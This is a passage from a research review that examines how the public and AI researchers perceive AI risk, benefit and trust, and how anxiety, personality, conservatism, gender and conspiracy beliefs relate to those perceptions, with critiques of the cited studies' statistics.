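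Researchers who gave higher average risk ratings tended to give lower average benefit ratings, but the correlation was weaker than among the public (−0.30 compared with −0.64). Perceived risk was also less strongly related to researchers' overall view of AI, measured as valence. With perceived benefit held constant, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with valence 0.20 points lower among researchers and 0.36 points lower among the public. The coefficients for benefit were closer, at 0.62 for researchers and 0.70 for the public.

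The test Brauner and colleagues used doesn't establish their claim that the two groups make significantly different trade-offs. They combined the groups in one regression with a term for group membership, which can show that researchers view AI more or less favourably at the same levels of risk and benefit, but not that they weigh risk differently. The separate regressions are better evidence, because their risk coefficients differ by 0.166, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference (0.066), which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

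The difference disappears in the comparison across statements, where risk and benefit correlated at −0.53 among researchers and −0.52 among the public, and the coefficients for risk were −0.48 and −0.50. Researchers therefore disliked the riskier developments about as much as the public did. But a researcher who saw more risk in AI than most colleagues was only slightly more negative about it overall. Researchers may judge each use of AI more on its own merits, with less influence from their general attitude to AI, so it would be misleading to say without qualification that experts discount risk. Brauner and colleagues suggest instead that familiarity with AI makes its risks matter less to experts, but then the researchers should also have given risk less weight when comparing statements.

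### Social risk and social value

People in the German survey rated the risk to themselves, while Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, asked about society. They measured social risk with three questions, about whether AI is risky in general, for privacy and for society. They measured social value with three more, such as whether AI helps society progress.

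In their first study, 291 people from Poland, Portugal, the UK and many other countries answered these questions about AI in general. Social risk and social value correlated at −0.31, which means they shared about 10% of their variance. This figure is more realistic for an ordinary survey than −0.64, because each person judged AI as a whole, once, instead of rating 15 separate developments. A correlation this weak is also compatible with many people thinking AI is both valuable and risky.

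In the second study, 399 people from the US and the UK each rated about half of 25 applications, including voice assistants, targeted advertising and assisted surgery. Across applications, the correlation between average risk and average value was −0.57, close to the German result. The correlation across people is unclear. Gabbiadini and colleagues write that it was negative, as in the first study, but their table lists it as +0.20. If the table is right, this is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, with a negative correlation across applications and a positive one across people. If the table is missing a minus sign, the correlation across people is weakly negative.

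Gabbiadini and colleagues report that people rated chatbots for political propaganda as the most valuable and least risky of 25 AI applications, and medical applications as the riskiest. They offer explanations for both results, such as people's limited understanding of how algorithms create echo chambers. A simpler explanation is that they swapped the labels "risk" and "value" when they compared the applications. Averaging their figures for all 25 applications gives 3.00 for value and 2.79 for risk, but their table of results across people gives 2.78 for value and 2.99 for risk. Reversing the labels would make the averages match to within 0.01, with propaganda chatbots the riskiest and medical applications the most valuable. That would also fit the ratings of the German respondents, who considered medical diagnosis the most useful development on their list.

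Swapping the risk and value labels would not change the correlation of −0.57, because correlation does not depend on the order of the variables. But this study is not reliable evidence that the public considers medical AI especially dangerous.

### An explanation without feelings

People could also connect risk with benefit by reasoning. A reliable system is usually both more useful and safer than an unreliable one. For example, software that rarely misreads scans helps more patients and harms fewer. Someone who learns that a hospital finds its scan-reading software useful therefore has evidence that the software is reliable, and so evidence that it is safe.

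Suppose a person thinks a new diagnostic system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable system has a 90% chance of being useful and a 10% chance of being dangerous. An unreliable one has a 30% chance of being useful and a 50% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that usefulness and danger are related only through reliability. Before learning anything more, the person should put the chance of danger at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%.

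When the person then learns that the system is useful, the probability that it is reliable rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%, and the chance of danger falls to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. Learning instead that the system is dangerous would lower the chance that it is useful from 60% to 40%, and neither inference requires the person to like or dislike the system.

This explanation fits much of the evidence. It fits driverless cars, automated aircraft and medical diagnosis, where an important danger is that the system makes a mistake. It also fits the correlation across people, because someone who thinks AI is generally reliable should rate many of its uses as both safer and more useful. It can also explain the experiment by Finucane and colleagues in which people judged nuclear power more beneficial after reading that its risks were low, since a low accident rate is evidence of a reliable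 plant.

The results for AI researchers also fit if researchers agree more than the public does about how reliable AI is. Differences in that belief would then produce a weaker inverse relation among researchers. Applications would still differ in reliability, so the correlation across statements could stay as strong as it is for the public.

But reliability can't explain the ratings of systems that are dangerous because they work. The Germans rated AI that supervises their private lives at +67 for risk and −28 for benefit, and making such a system more accurate would hardly make it safer for the people it watches. People may object to its purpose. Someone who doesn't want to be watched has a reason to call surveillance both risky and useless, and that reason may come with strong feelings but doesn't depend on them. The same applies to criminal misuse, where greater reliability mostly helps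 the criminal.

Finucane and colleagues found a stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit when students had only a few seconds for each rating. A quick general impression also explains this result better than reliability does, because hurrying people gives them no new information about how reliable anything is and leaves them less time to reason about it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling all participants how often a system makes mistakes and then varying benefits unrelated to its reliability. For example, half the participants could read that a diagnostic system will be free for patients, and the other half that it will be expensive. If participants judged the free system less dangerous, inferences about reliability could not be the reason.

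## Trust in developers, governments and AI systems

If trust works for AI as it seems to for other hazards, people who trust AI companies, governments or AI systems should see less danger in AI. American data mostly fit this prediction, but a large Chinese survey does not. Researchers also disagree about whether trust makes people feel safe or only reflects a favourable view they already hold.

### Whom Americans trust

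Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans in June 2018 how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies. To manage AI, 41% had that much confidence in technology companies but only 26% in the federal government. People trusted each big company less than "tech companies" as a group. More than 40% had no confidence at all in Facebook to develop AI, though the survey came shortly after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data. Answers about companies in general may therefore not show what people think of a particular developer.

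Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the result is unfavorable to AI companies.

The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that trust in companies fell from 41% to 15%. The change in ranking is slightly better evidence of a decline. Technology companies ranked well above the federal government in 2018, and AI companies ranked below it in 2025, though the two groups of companies are not quite the same.

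About 6% of Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted every institution more than the general public did, and they worried less about every harm the survey asked about. That fits the prediction that people with more trust worry less, but these users were also younger, more often male and keener on new technology, any of which could explain both results. Anthropic does not report a correlation between trust and worry across individuals.

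### Three objects of trust

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) reported correlations between trust and perceived AI risk, separating trust in governments, companies and AI systems. Their data come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted from May to July 2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging four answers on a seven-point scale, about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. Agreement averaged 3.86 for extinction and 5.07 for harm to future generations.

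The score for governments comes from a single question about how much people trust them as one of the "parts" of AI systems. The score for companies combines a similar question with two others, about whether the creators of AI put safety over profits and whether they can control all current and future versions of it. The score for AI systems averages trust in chatbots, large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), robots and game-playing AI. The last column of the table, calculated from the published correlations, gives the standardised coefficient for each kind of trust when the other two are held constant.

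| Trust in | Average (1–7) | Correlation with perceived risk | Coefficient with the other two constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 3.09 | −0.31 | about 0 |
| AI companies | 3.34 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| AI systems | 3.91 | −0.43 | −0.31 |

People with more trust in developers, governments or AI systems tended to see AI as less risky. These correlations between trust and perceived risk are stronger than the −0.22 that Pauer and colleagues found for other hazards. Trust in AI systems shares about 18% of its variance with perceived risk.

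People who trust AI developers, governments or AI systems tend to trust the other two as well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.68. Among people with the same levels of trust in developers and in AI systems, those who trust governments more don't see less danger from AI. Trust in governments could still matter indirectly, because some people may trust developers on the expectation that governments will supervise them. Comparing people with equal trust in developers would hide that effect.

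Bullock and colleagues also used a broader government score, which adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, as distinct from whether people trust them to do so. That score correlated at only −0.12 with perceived risk.

Part of the correlation for companies probably arises because the trust and risk questions overlap, as with the ATAI Fear score. Someone who doubts that AI's creators can control it is close to saying that AI is dangerous.

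### Trust and support for regulation

The main outcome for Bullock and colleagues was support for regulation, not perceived risk. They asked people whether they supported slowing AI development and banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. The first set of regressions predicted support from the three kinds of trust (using the broader score for government), demographics and exposure to AI. The second set added perceived risk. The table gives the standardised coefficients.

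| Predictor | Slowdown | Slowdown, risk added | Bans | Bans, risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies. Controlling for it roughly halved the coefficients for trust in AI systems and eliminated the link between trust in companies and opposition to bans. Trusting people may therefore oppose regulation largely because they see less danger.

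Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust government more favour regulation, but this is true only when comparing people with the same level of trust in companies and AI systems. On the single question about trust, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowdowns (correlation of −0.28) and bans (−0.20). With the broader score, the correlations were close to zero. People who trust governments usually also trust companies and AI, and trust in companies and AI is associated with opposing regulation.

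In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in the various organisations did not predict support for developing AI. Their regression probably did not test this. It has a coefficient for each type of organisation, such as corporate or governmental, measured against a reference group of universities, non-profits and others. A reference group is useful for comparing types of organisation, but not for measuring how much people trust them. If the coefficients only show which organisations people rated, they should be near zero whatever the effect of trust, because each person rated a random selection. If they show how the effect of trust differs between types, they could be near zero even if trust matters for all of them.

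### Vigilant trust in China

In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) found that trust does not simply go with lower perceived risk. They used an in-person household survey conducted across China between October 2024 and February 2025, with 10,294 valid responses. Their main analysis covers only 6,617 of these because it excludes people who answered "do not know" to key questions. The results therefore describe people with opinions about AI better than they describe the whole population.

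The survey measured four aspects of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to rely on it (trusting stance) and beliefs that it is competent, well-intentioned (benevolence) and principled (integrity). Perceived risk was the average of eight answers about harms such as job losses, privacy violations and biased algorithms.

Of the four aspects of trust, only benevolence was clearly associated with lower perceived risk. When the other aspects of trust and people's knowledge of AI were held constant, perceived risk was 0.20 points lower for each extra point of benevolence on the seven-point scale, and 0.07 points higher for each extra point of trusting stance. Competence and integrity had no clear link to perceived risk, although all four aspects were associated with higher perceived benefits.

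Ding and colleagues call this pattern vigilant trust. They suggest that people who are open to AI pay more attention to information about it, and so notice more of both its dangers and its benefits. They acknowledge that they inferred this vigilance from the pattern of answers and did not measure it. The positive link is also tiny. Someone at the top of the trusting-stance scale would see about 0.4 points more risk than someone at the bottom.

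A habit of agreeing with statements could produce the same result. Suppose, as before, that this habit accounts for 20% of the variance in each answer. A true correlation of −0.20 between trust and perceived risk would then appear as 0.80 × (−0.20) + 0.20 = +0.04. The observed correlations for trusting stance, competence and integrity were all between +0.03 and +0.04.

The data contain other signs of this habit. The questionnaire had a second statement about competence, but agreeing with this one expressed wariness. After Ding and colleagues reversed its scores, answers to the two statements correlated at only 0.13, as one would expect if many people agreed with both. Ding and colleagues dropped the wary statement. Perceived risk and perceived benefit also correlated slightly positively (+0.07), whereas the affect heuristic predicts a negative correlation.

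To check for this kind of problem, Ding and colleagues tested whether a single factor explained more than half of the variance in all the answers. It explained 21.5%, but an answering habit that accounted for a fifth of the variance could easily pass that test. But a habit that affected every answer equally would not explain why benevolence, at −0.22, differs so much from the other three, so people do seem to see less danger in AI when they believe it acts in their interest.

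### Competence and good intentions

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found nearly the reverse, that competence mattered more than good intentions. In their experiment, 1,256 people, over 90% of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. Each person talked to one of eight randomly assigned versions, which differed in their picture, their name ("David" or a bot number) and how human their conversation was. Participants then rated their cognitive trust (confidence in the chatbot's competence and reliability), their affective trust (a sense of its warmth and goodwill) and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

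Each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.36 points less perceived risk on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of affective trust was associated with 0.11 points more perceived risk, but this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). When Reani and colleagues also accounted for how much people said they knew about finance, the affective trust coefficient fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant. People who claimed more financial knowledge felt more affective trust and saw more risk, which may explain much of the link. These results give little support to the abstract's suggestion that affective trust lowers perceived risk, and only weak evidence that affective trust raises it.

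The experiment doesn't show that cognitive trust lowers perceived risk, because its eight versions produced no significant differences in either kind of trust. People's trust differed for other reasons, such as past experience with chatbots, and those reasons may also have affected the risk they perceived.

The results from China and from the investment experiment are compatible if the kind of trust that matters to people depends on the danger. The main danger in following investment advice is that the advice is bad, so a competent adviser is a safer one. But competence does little to reassure someone who worries that AI will take their job or invade their privacy, because a more capable system could do both more effectively. That person would need to believe that the system, or whoever controls it, means well. A single question about trust can't distinguish belief in competence from belief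 in good intentions, so a weak average correlation between trust and perceived risk may hide a strong one for a particular danger.

### Predicting trust from fear

In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) used regression to predict trust in AI, rather than using trust as a predictor. They surveyed 1,040 people in the UK and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in AI averaged 2.48 in the UK and 3.41 in Japan. The table shows the difference in trust in AI associated with a one-point increase in each predictor, holding the others constant.

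| Predictor | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that "AI scares me" | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Optimism about AI | +0.37 | +0.22 |
| Trust in government | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Trust in university scientists | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Trust in people generally | +0.09 | +0.11 |

Pickering and colleagues suggest that people extend their trust in institutions to the technology. If so, trust in government could lower perceived risk by increasing trust in AI. That would explain why, in the AIMS data, trust in government has no link to perceived risk when comparing people who have the same level of trust in AI and the same level of trust in AI companies.

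In Japan, workers who expected AI to replace them trusted it slightly more than others did. Pickering and colleagues suggest that people in an ageing country with too few workers may welcome automation. Alternatively, some workers may take "trust" to mean confidence that AI works, since only AI that works could take their jobs.

In the AIMS data, trust in AI systems and perceived danger have a correlation of −0.43. Researchers usually predict perceived risk from trust, but the correlation is the same if they predict trust from perceived risk, so neither regression shows that trust reduces perceived risk or that fear reduces trust.

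### Two models from research on gene technology

Researchers who studied attitudes to gene technology and genetically modified (GM) food had the same problem and proposed two models. Michael Siegrist developed the first in studies published in 1999 and 2000. In his model, trust in the companies and scientists working on a technology leads people to judge it safer and more useful, which makes them more willing to accept it.

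In the second account, which Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer proposed in 2002, people start with a general attitude to the technology. Someone who approves of GM food tends to say that it is safe and useful and that its regulators are trustworthy. All three judgments express that approval, and trust does not cause the other two. Researchers call this the associationist view. It resembles the affect heuristic but adds trust to the judgments that a feeling can shape.

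Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the models using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food. They concluded that trust was an expression of how acceptable people found GM food rather than a cause of that acceptability. Feelings about GM food also accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common. Because the data came from surveys, they can show which model fits better but not what would happen if people's trust changed.

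The AIMS data allow a rough comparison for AI. Trust in AI systems had a correlation of −0.43 with perceived risk, which had a correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown. If trust affected support only by changing perceived risk, the correlation between trust and support would be the product of these two, −0.26. The actual correlation was −0.46, so perceived risk can't explain all of it. A general attitude to AI could explain the rest, but so could perceived benefit, which is part of Siegrist's model and which Bullock and colleagues did not measure.

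The simple chain works much better for trust in companies and support for bans, where it implies a correlation of −0.25 (−0.39 × 0.64) and the actual correlation was −0.26. A single underlying factor, such as a general attitude, could also reproduce these correlations, but it can fit almost any three correlations of this kind, so the fit isn't evidence for it.

### What would tell the models apart

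In a literature review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concluded that most studies use surveys, which provide limited information about causes, and called for more experiments. An experiment could lower trust in one AI developer without giving any information about safety, for example by having half the participants read that the developer had misreported its finances. If trust shapes perceived risk, these participants should judge that developer's systems more dangerous, but not similar systems from other companies. If the story instead made them dislike AI in general, they should judge all the systems more dangerous.

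Another experiment could change participants' attitude to AI and measure their trust in the regulator. Participants could read about a valuable medical use of AI, with no mention of who regulates AI or how well. The associationist view predicts that they would then trust the regulator more, whereas if trust comes first, the reading would give them no reason to trust it more.

Pauer and colleagues describe a study that measured people's trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident. That trust predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards, and the accident can't have caused it. But an existing favourable attitude to nuclear power may have shaped both their trust and their later response, so the study doesn't rule out the associationist view.

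The two models could also apply to different people. Siegrist concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group. Someone who has never thought about AI may follow a trusted regulator, while someone with a strong view of AI may judge the regulator by whether it agrees with them.

### When relying on trust is reasonable

People who can't inspect a system often have good reason to rely on someone who can. How much they should rely on a source depends on how often that source would call a dangerous system safe.

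Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an independent tester would call 95% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones safe. If the tester calls this system safe, that chance falls to (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95), or about 3%. A developer that wants to sell its product might call 98% of safe systems and 80% of dangerous ones safe, so its assurance would lower the chance only to about 17%.

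A warning from the same developer would be much more informative. If the developer warns about the remaining 20% of dangerous systems and 2% of safe ones, its warning raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to 71%. But some companies may warn about their products to make them sound powerful. If the developer warned about 15% of safe systems instead of 2%, its warning would raise the chance of danger to only 25%.

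People who correctly judge a developer to be honest may still misjudge the danger of its system, because the developer may not know the danger itself. A developer that sincerely believes its system is safe, but has no good way to detect a hidden fault, will give the same assurance whether or not the fault exists.

Trust is also a poor guide when it depends on something unrelated to safety. In the investment experiment, people who found the chatbot more human-like had more confidence in its competence (*r* = 0.39), although seeming human is no evidence that a chatbot gives sound financial advice. If the associationist view is right, some people trust AI developers only because they like AI, so their trust gives them no further reason to think AI is safe. Pickering and colleagues warn that such misplaced trust may increase harm where oversight is weak.

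Distrust can be just as reasonable. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic argued that public conflicts over risk come largely from distrust of those who assess and manage it, rather than from ignorance or irrationality. Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies, as one would expect of people who take commercial incentives into account. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answer was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three. Liability could make a company's assurances more trustworthy by making false ones expensive. If it led the developer in the example to call only 40% of dangerous systems safe, instead of 80%, the same assurance would lower the chance of danger to about 9%.

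## Fear, anxiety and personality

The third prediction, that people who fear AI judge it riskier, is hard to test fairly because being afraid of AI and calling it dangerous mean nearly the same thing. One way around this is to measure general traits that don't concern AI, such as anxiety about most things, suspicion, conservatism or unwillingness to gamble. If people who score high on these traits also judge AI more dangerous, similar wording in the questions can't be the reason, and their opinion of AI is unlikely to have caused the traits.

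### Fear of AI and other fears

Liang and Lee (2017) used a survey from May 2015 in which a representative sample of American adults rated how afraid they were of many things, from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). Four of these were robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. The average rating for these four was 1.93, or roughly "slightly afraid". They sorted the 1,489 respondents into groups with similar answers, and 26% fell into the two most fearful groups.

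Women, older people and people with less education or income were slightly more afraid. Gender, age, education, income and employment together explained less than 3% of the variance in fear. People who watched more science fiction were also slightly more afraid (*r* = 0.06).

Other fears predicted fear of AI better. Fear of AI correlated at 0.36 with fear of drones, 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.23 with fear of unemployment. The loneliness correlation is the most informative because loneliness has little to do with AI. Fear of loneliness still predicted fear of AI at least as well as fear of unemployment did, even though one of the four AI questions was about jobs. Some people may be more fearful in general, but a habit of choosing high numbers could produce the same correlations.

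In a later wave of the same survey series, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, compared with 19.3% for catching influenza. The 49.2% figure comes from a single question about jobs, so it doesn't show that fear of AI has nearly doubled since 2015.

### Anxious people

Measuring anxiety itself is a more direct approach. Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *From Locus of Control to Fear*, gave Liang and Lee's four questions to 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine. They also measured intolerance of uncertainty, with statements such as "I find it stressful not knowing what will happen in the future". People who found uncertainty harder to bear were more afraid of AI. People's sense of control over their own lives was not directly related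 to their fear. The participants passed the survey link on to one another, and three-quarters were women, so they don't represent young people in those countries.

Similarly, Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017) reports that Americans who fear robots, AI and technology they don't understand are also more likely to have anxiety-related mental health problems. Jo's psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), describes a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress about AI and other technology was associated with symptoms of anxiety (standardised coefficient 0.34). Jo notes that AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis, and that clinicians have to distinguish it from realistic concerns such as losing a job.

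So anxious people seem to be more afraid of AI. But all of these studies measured fear or stress, not how dangerous people think AI is. An anxious person and a calm person could agree on how dangerous AI is and differ only in how much it frightens them.

### Personality and attitudes to AI

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, compared several personality traits with people's overall view of AI. They first built a 12-item attitude scale, the ATTARI-12, with equal numbers of statements about thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour. Half the statements in each group are positive and half are negative, so a habit of agreeing with everything largely cancels out in the total score.

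Stein and colleagues also used the scale to check how much wording matters. In a sample of 490 Americans, one general attitude accounted for 79% of the variance the statements had in common, and a separate tendency to answer negatively worded statements in a similar way accounted for the other 21%. Once they allowed for wording, treating thoughts and feelings as separate factors barely improved the model. People who had favourable thoughts about AI also tended to have favourable feelings about it, so the scale barely distinguished the two.

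They then gave the scale to 298 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about two-thirds of them men. They added predictors to a regression in four steps:

| Step | Predictors added | Extra variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age and gender | 2% (not significant) |
| 2 | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | 8% |
| 3 | Machiavellianism, psychopathy, narcissism | Less than 1% (not significant) |
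| 4 | Conspiracy mentality | 4% |

Neuroticism, the tendency to be tense and easily upset, is the trait closest to general anxiety. Stein and colleagues expected neurotic people to view AI more negatively, but the correlation was only −0.07, and in the final regression the coefficient was slightly positive (+0.10). Neither was statistically significant. With 298 people, a correlation of −0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.04. The study therefore rules out a strong link between neuroticism and attitudes to AI in this group, but not a weak one.

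The three "dark" traits in step 3 (manipulativeness, callous impulsiveness and self-importance) did not predict attitudes either. Stein and colleagues had guessed that manipulative people would dislike AI because it might expose them, and that the other two traits would predict more positive views. They suggest that such people may see AI as both a useful tool and a threat to their schemes.

In the final regression, only three predictors were significant. Agreeable people viewed AI more positively (+0.27), while older people (−0.17) and people with a stronger conspiracy mentality (−0.22) viewed it more negatively. Conspiracy mentality is a general suspicion that powerful people hide what they do. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that the public never hears about many important events. People one standard deviation higher in conspiracy mentality had attitudes about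 0.18 points more negative on the five-point scale.

Stein and colleagues connect both personality results to trust, since agreeable people tend to trust others and conspiracy-minded people do not. If this explanation is right, the results support the second prediction better than the third. The results also avoid a weakness of most research on trust in AI, because a general suspicion of governments can't be an expression of someone's opinion of AI. But the study measured attitudes toward AI, and people can dislike AI for reasons other than danger.

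### Conservatism

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, drew on research suggesting that conservatives react more strongly to threats and uncertainty. They asked 400 Americans on Mechanical Turk how socially conservative they were and how risky it is to rely on AI. With age, gender, education and income held constant, the standardised coefficient for conservatism as a predictor of perceived risk was 0.14 for medical diagnosis and 0.22 for driverless cars. For AI in general it was 0.08, which was not significant.

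Castelo and Ward suggest that "AI in general" makes people think of trivial uses such as music recommendations, where there is little to fear. A later study of 502 people supports this. Conservatism predicted the perceived risk of AI that drives a car (0.27) but not of AI that recommends music (0.04).

The explanation fits the first study less well. Before answering, its participants had read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. If conservatives are more sensitive to threats of every kind, that text should have made AI in general seem especially dangerous to them. The three coefficients also have standard errors of about 0.05, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

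In the data that Travis M. analysed, more conservative Americans were no more worried than others about any of 16 AI harms, and were less worried about two. Conservatism may matter mainly when people imagine trusting a machine with their own lives. Conservatism may also mean something different now that AI is a political issue.

Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they see more risk in it. Once they accounted for perceived risk, conservatism no longer predicted comfort with driverless cars or AI diagnosis. They acknowledge that the data also fit other causal orders. For example, someone who dislikes the idea of a driverless car may call it risky for that reason.

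### Gender and willingness to take risks

In Castelo and Ward's first study, women rated the risk of AI 7 to 11 points higher than men did on a 100-point scale. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues tried to explain this kind of gap in a January 2026 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. In November 2023, they asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reports averages of 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men on a ten-point scale. If the standard deviation was around 2.5 points, that gap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.10 between gender and perceived risk.

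*Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Borwein and colleagues, who measured attitudes to risk by asking participants to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so people who take the guaranteed money are averse to risk. The question mentions neither AI nor feelings. Borwein and colleagues concluded that women see more risk in AI mainly because they are more risk-averse and because their education and occupations leave them more exposed to its economic effects.

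People who perceive the same risk can differ in how averse they are to it. If two people agree that AI has a 10% chance of destroying their job, the more cautious one may still conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. Exposure is also distinct from emotion, since someone whose job AI could plausibly replace has a good reason to see more personal risk in it.

An experiment in the same survey helps separate caution from a general dislike of AI. Borwein and colleagues had participants read about a company adopting generative AI, and varied the chance that this would benefit its workforce. As that chance fell, women's support dropped more sharply than men's. According to Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, women were more sceptical only when the economic outcome was uncertain. If women simply felt more negative about AI, the gap should have remained when the benefits were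 certain.

Findings on gender also vary between studies. The survey in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found more AI anxiety among women, but Stein and colleagues found no gender difference in attitudes toward AI.

### When one fear of AI predicts another

Studies that use fears about AI as predictors report much larger effect sizes. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) gave 63 statements to 1,151 adults and grouped the statements into nine dimensions. Seven are kinds of worry, such as discomfort with using AI, fear of losing jobs to it and fear that it will revolt. The other two are confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI.

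Uğur and Dursun used five of these dimensions to predict general AI anxiety, measured with statements such as "I feel uneasy about the increasing role of AI in daily life". Age, gender, marital status, employment and AI use explained 8.3% of the variance, and adding the five dimensions raised this to 51.2%. The strongest predictors were the sense that people overlook AI's effects on society (0.36) and "technoparanoia" (0.35), which includes the belief that "AI is being secretly used to monitor society".

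Uğur and Dursun conclude that psychological dispositions drive AI anxiety more than demographics do. But the two strongest predictors are worries about AI, so the result mostly shows that people who worry about AI in one way also worry about it in others. The general concern factor shows a similar pattern. Uğur and Dursun did not measure anxiety about anything other than technology.

The regression also contains errors. The reported *F* statistic for the full model implies that it explained about 29% of the variance, not 51%. Willingness to learn about AI correlated at +0.61 with AI anxiety but had a regression coefficient of −0.17. By Uğur and Dursun's figures, the predictors overlap too little for both to be right. The simple correlations are probably a safer guide. General AI anxiety correlated at 0.60 with the sense that people overlook AI's effects and at 0.46 with technoparanoia.

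Women and men did not differ significantly in average general AI anxiety, though women scored slightly higher on technoparanoia and men were slightly less comfortable interacting with AI.

### Conspiracy beliefs about AI

The contrast between general and AI-specific measures is clearest for conspiracy theories. Stein and colleagues measured general suspicion of hidden plots, while Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, asked 300 Americans about plots involving AI. Five statements described people misusing AI, for instance to monitor citizens constantly, and five described plots by AI itself, such as "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity".

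Belief in these plots correlated at 0.63 with perceived threat to society and 0.59 with perceived threat to oneself. Zhao and colleagues propose that people who feel threatened look for someone to blame. It is at least as plausible that the belief causes the feeling of threat, since anyone who believes that AI is trying to control humanity has a reason to feel threatened by it.

Experiments also show that these worries depend on what people believe about a particular system. In the largest, 797 people in the United States and China read about an AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Some read that it served its users and others that it served the app's developers. Perceived threat to society averaged 2.51 on a seven-point scale in the first group and 3.48 in the second. It was also higher when the AI worked without instructions from users (3.24) than when it needed them (2.76). Conspiracy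 beliefs showed the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random, so anxious and suspicious people should have been about equally common in every group. The differences between groups must therefore come from what participants read. The result also strengthens a finding from China by Ding and colleagues, previously based only on a survey, that people see less danger in AI when they believe it acts in their interest.

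### Comparing the links

The table compares measures that mention AI with those that do not. The figures for conservatism are standardised coefficients, controlling for demographics, and the rest are correlations.

| Predictor | Names AI? | Outcome | Link | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in AI conspiracies | Yes | Perceived threat to society | +0.63 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Sense that people overlook AI's effects | Yes | AI anxiety | +0.60 | Uğur and Dursun |
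| Belief in AI conspiracies | Yes | Perceived threat to self | +0.59 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Technoparanoia | Yes | AI anxiety | +0.46 | Uğur and Dursun |
| Fear of loneliness | No | Fear of robots and AI | +0.25 | Liang and Lee |
| Conspiracy mentality | No | Positive attitude to AI | −0.22 | Stein and colleagues |
| Agreeableness | No | Positive attitude to AI | +0.22 | Stein and colleagues |
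| Neuroticism | No | Positive attitude to AI | −0.07 (not significant) | Stein and colleagues |
| Social conservatism | No | Perceived risk of driverless cars | +0.22 and +0.27 | Castelo and Ward |
| Social conservatism | No | Perceived risk of AI diagnosis | +0.14 | Castelo and Ward |
| Social conservatism | No | Perceived risk of AI in general | +0.08 (not significant) | Castelo and Ward |

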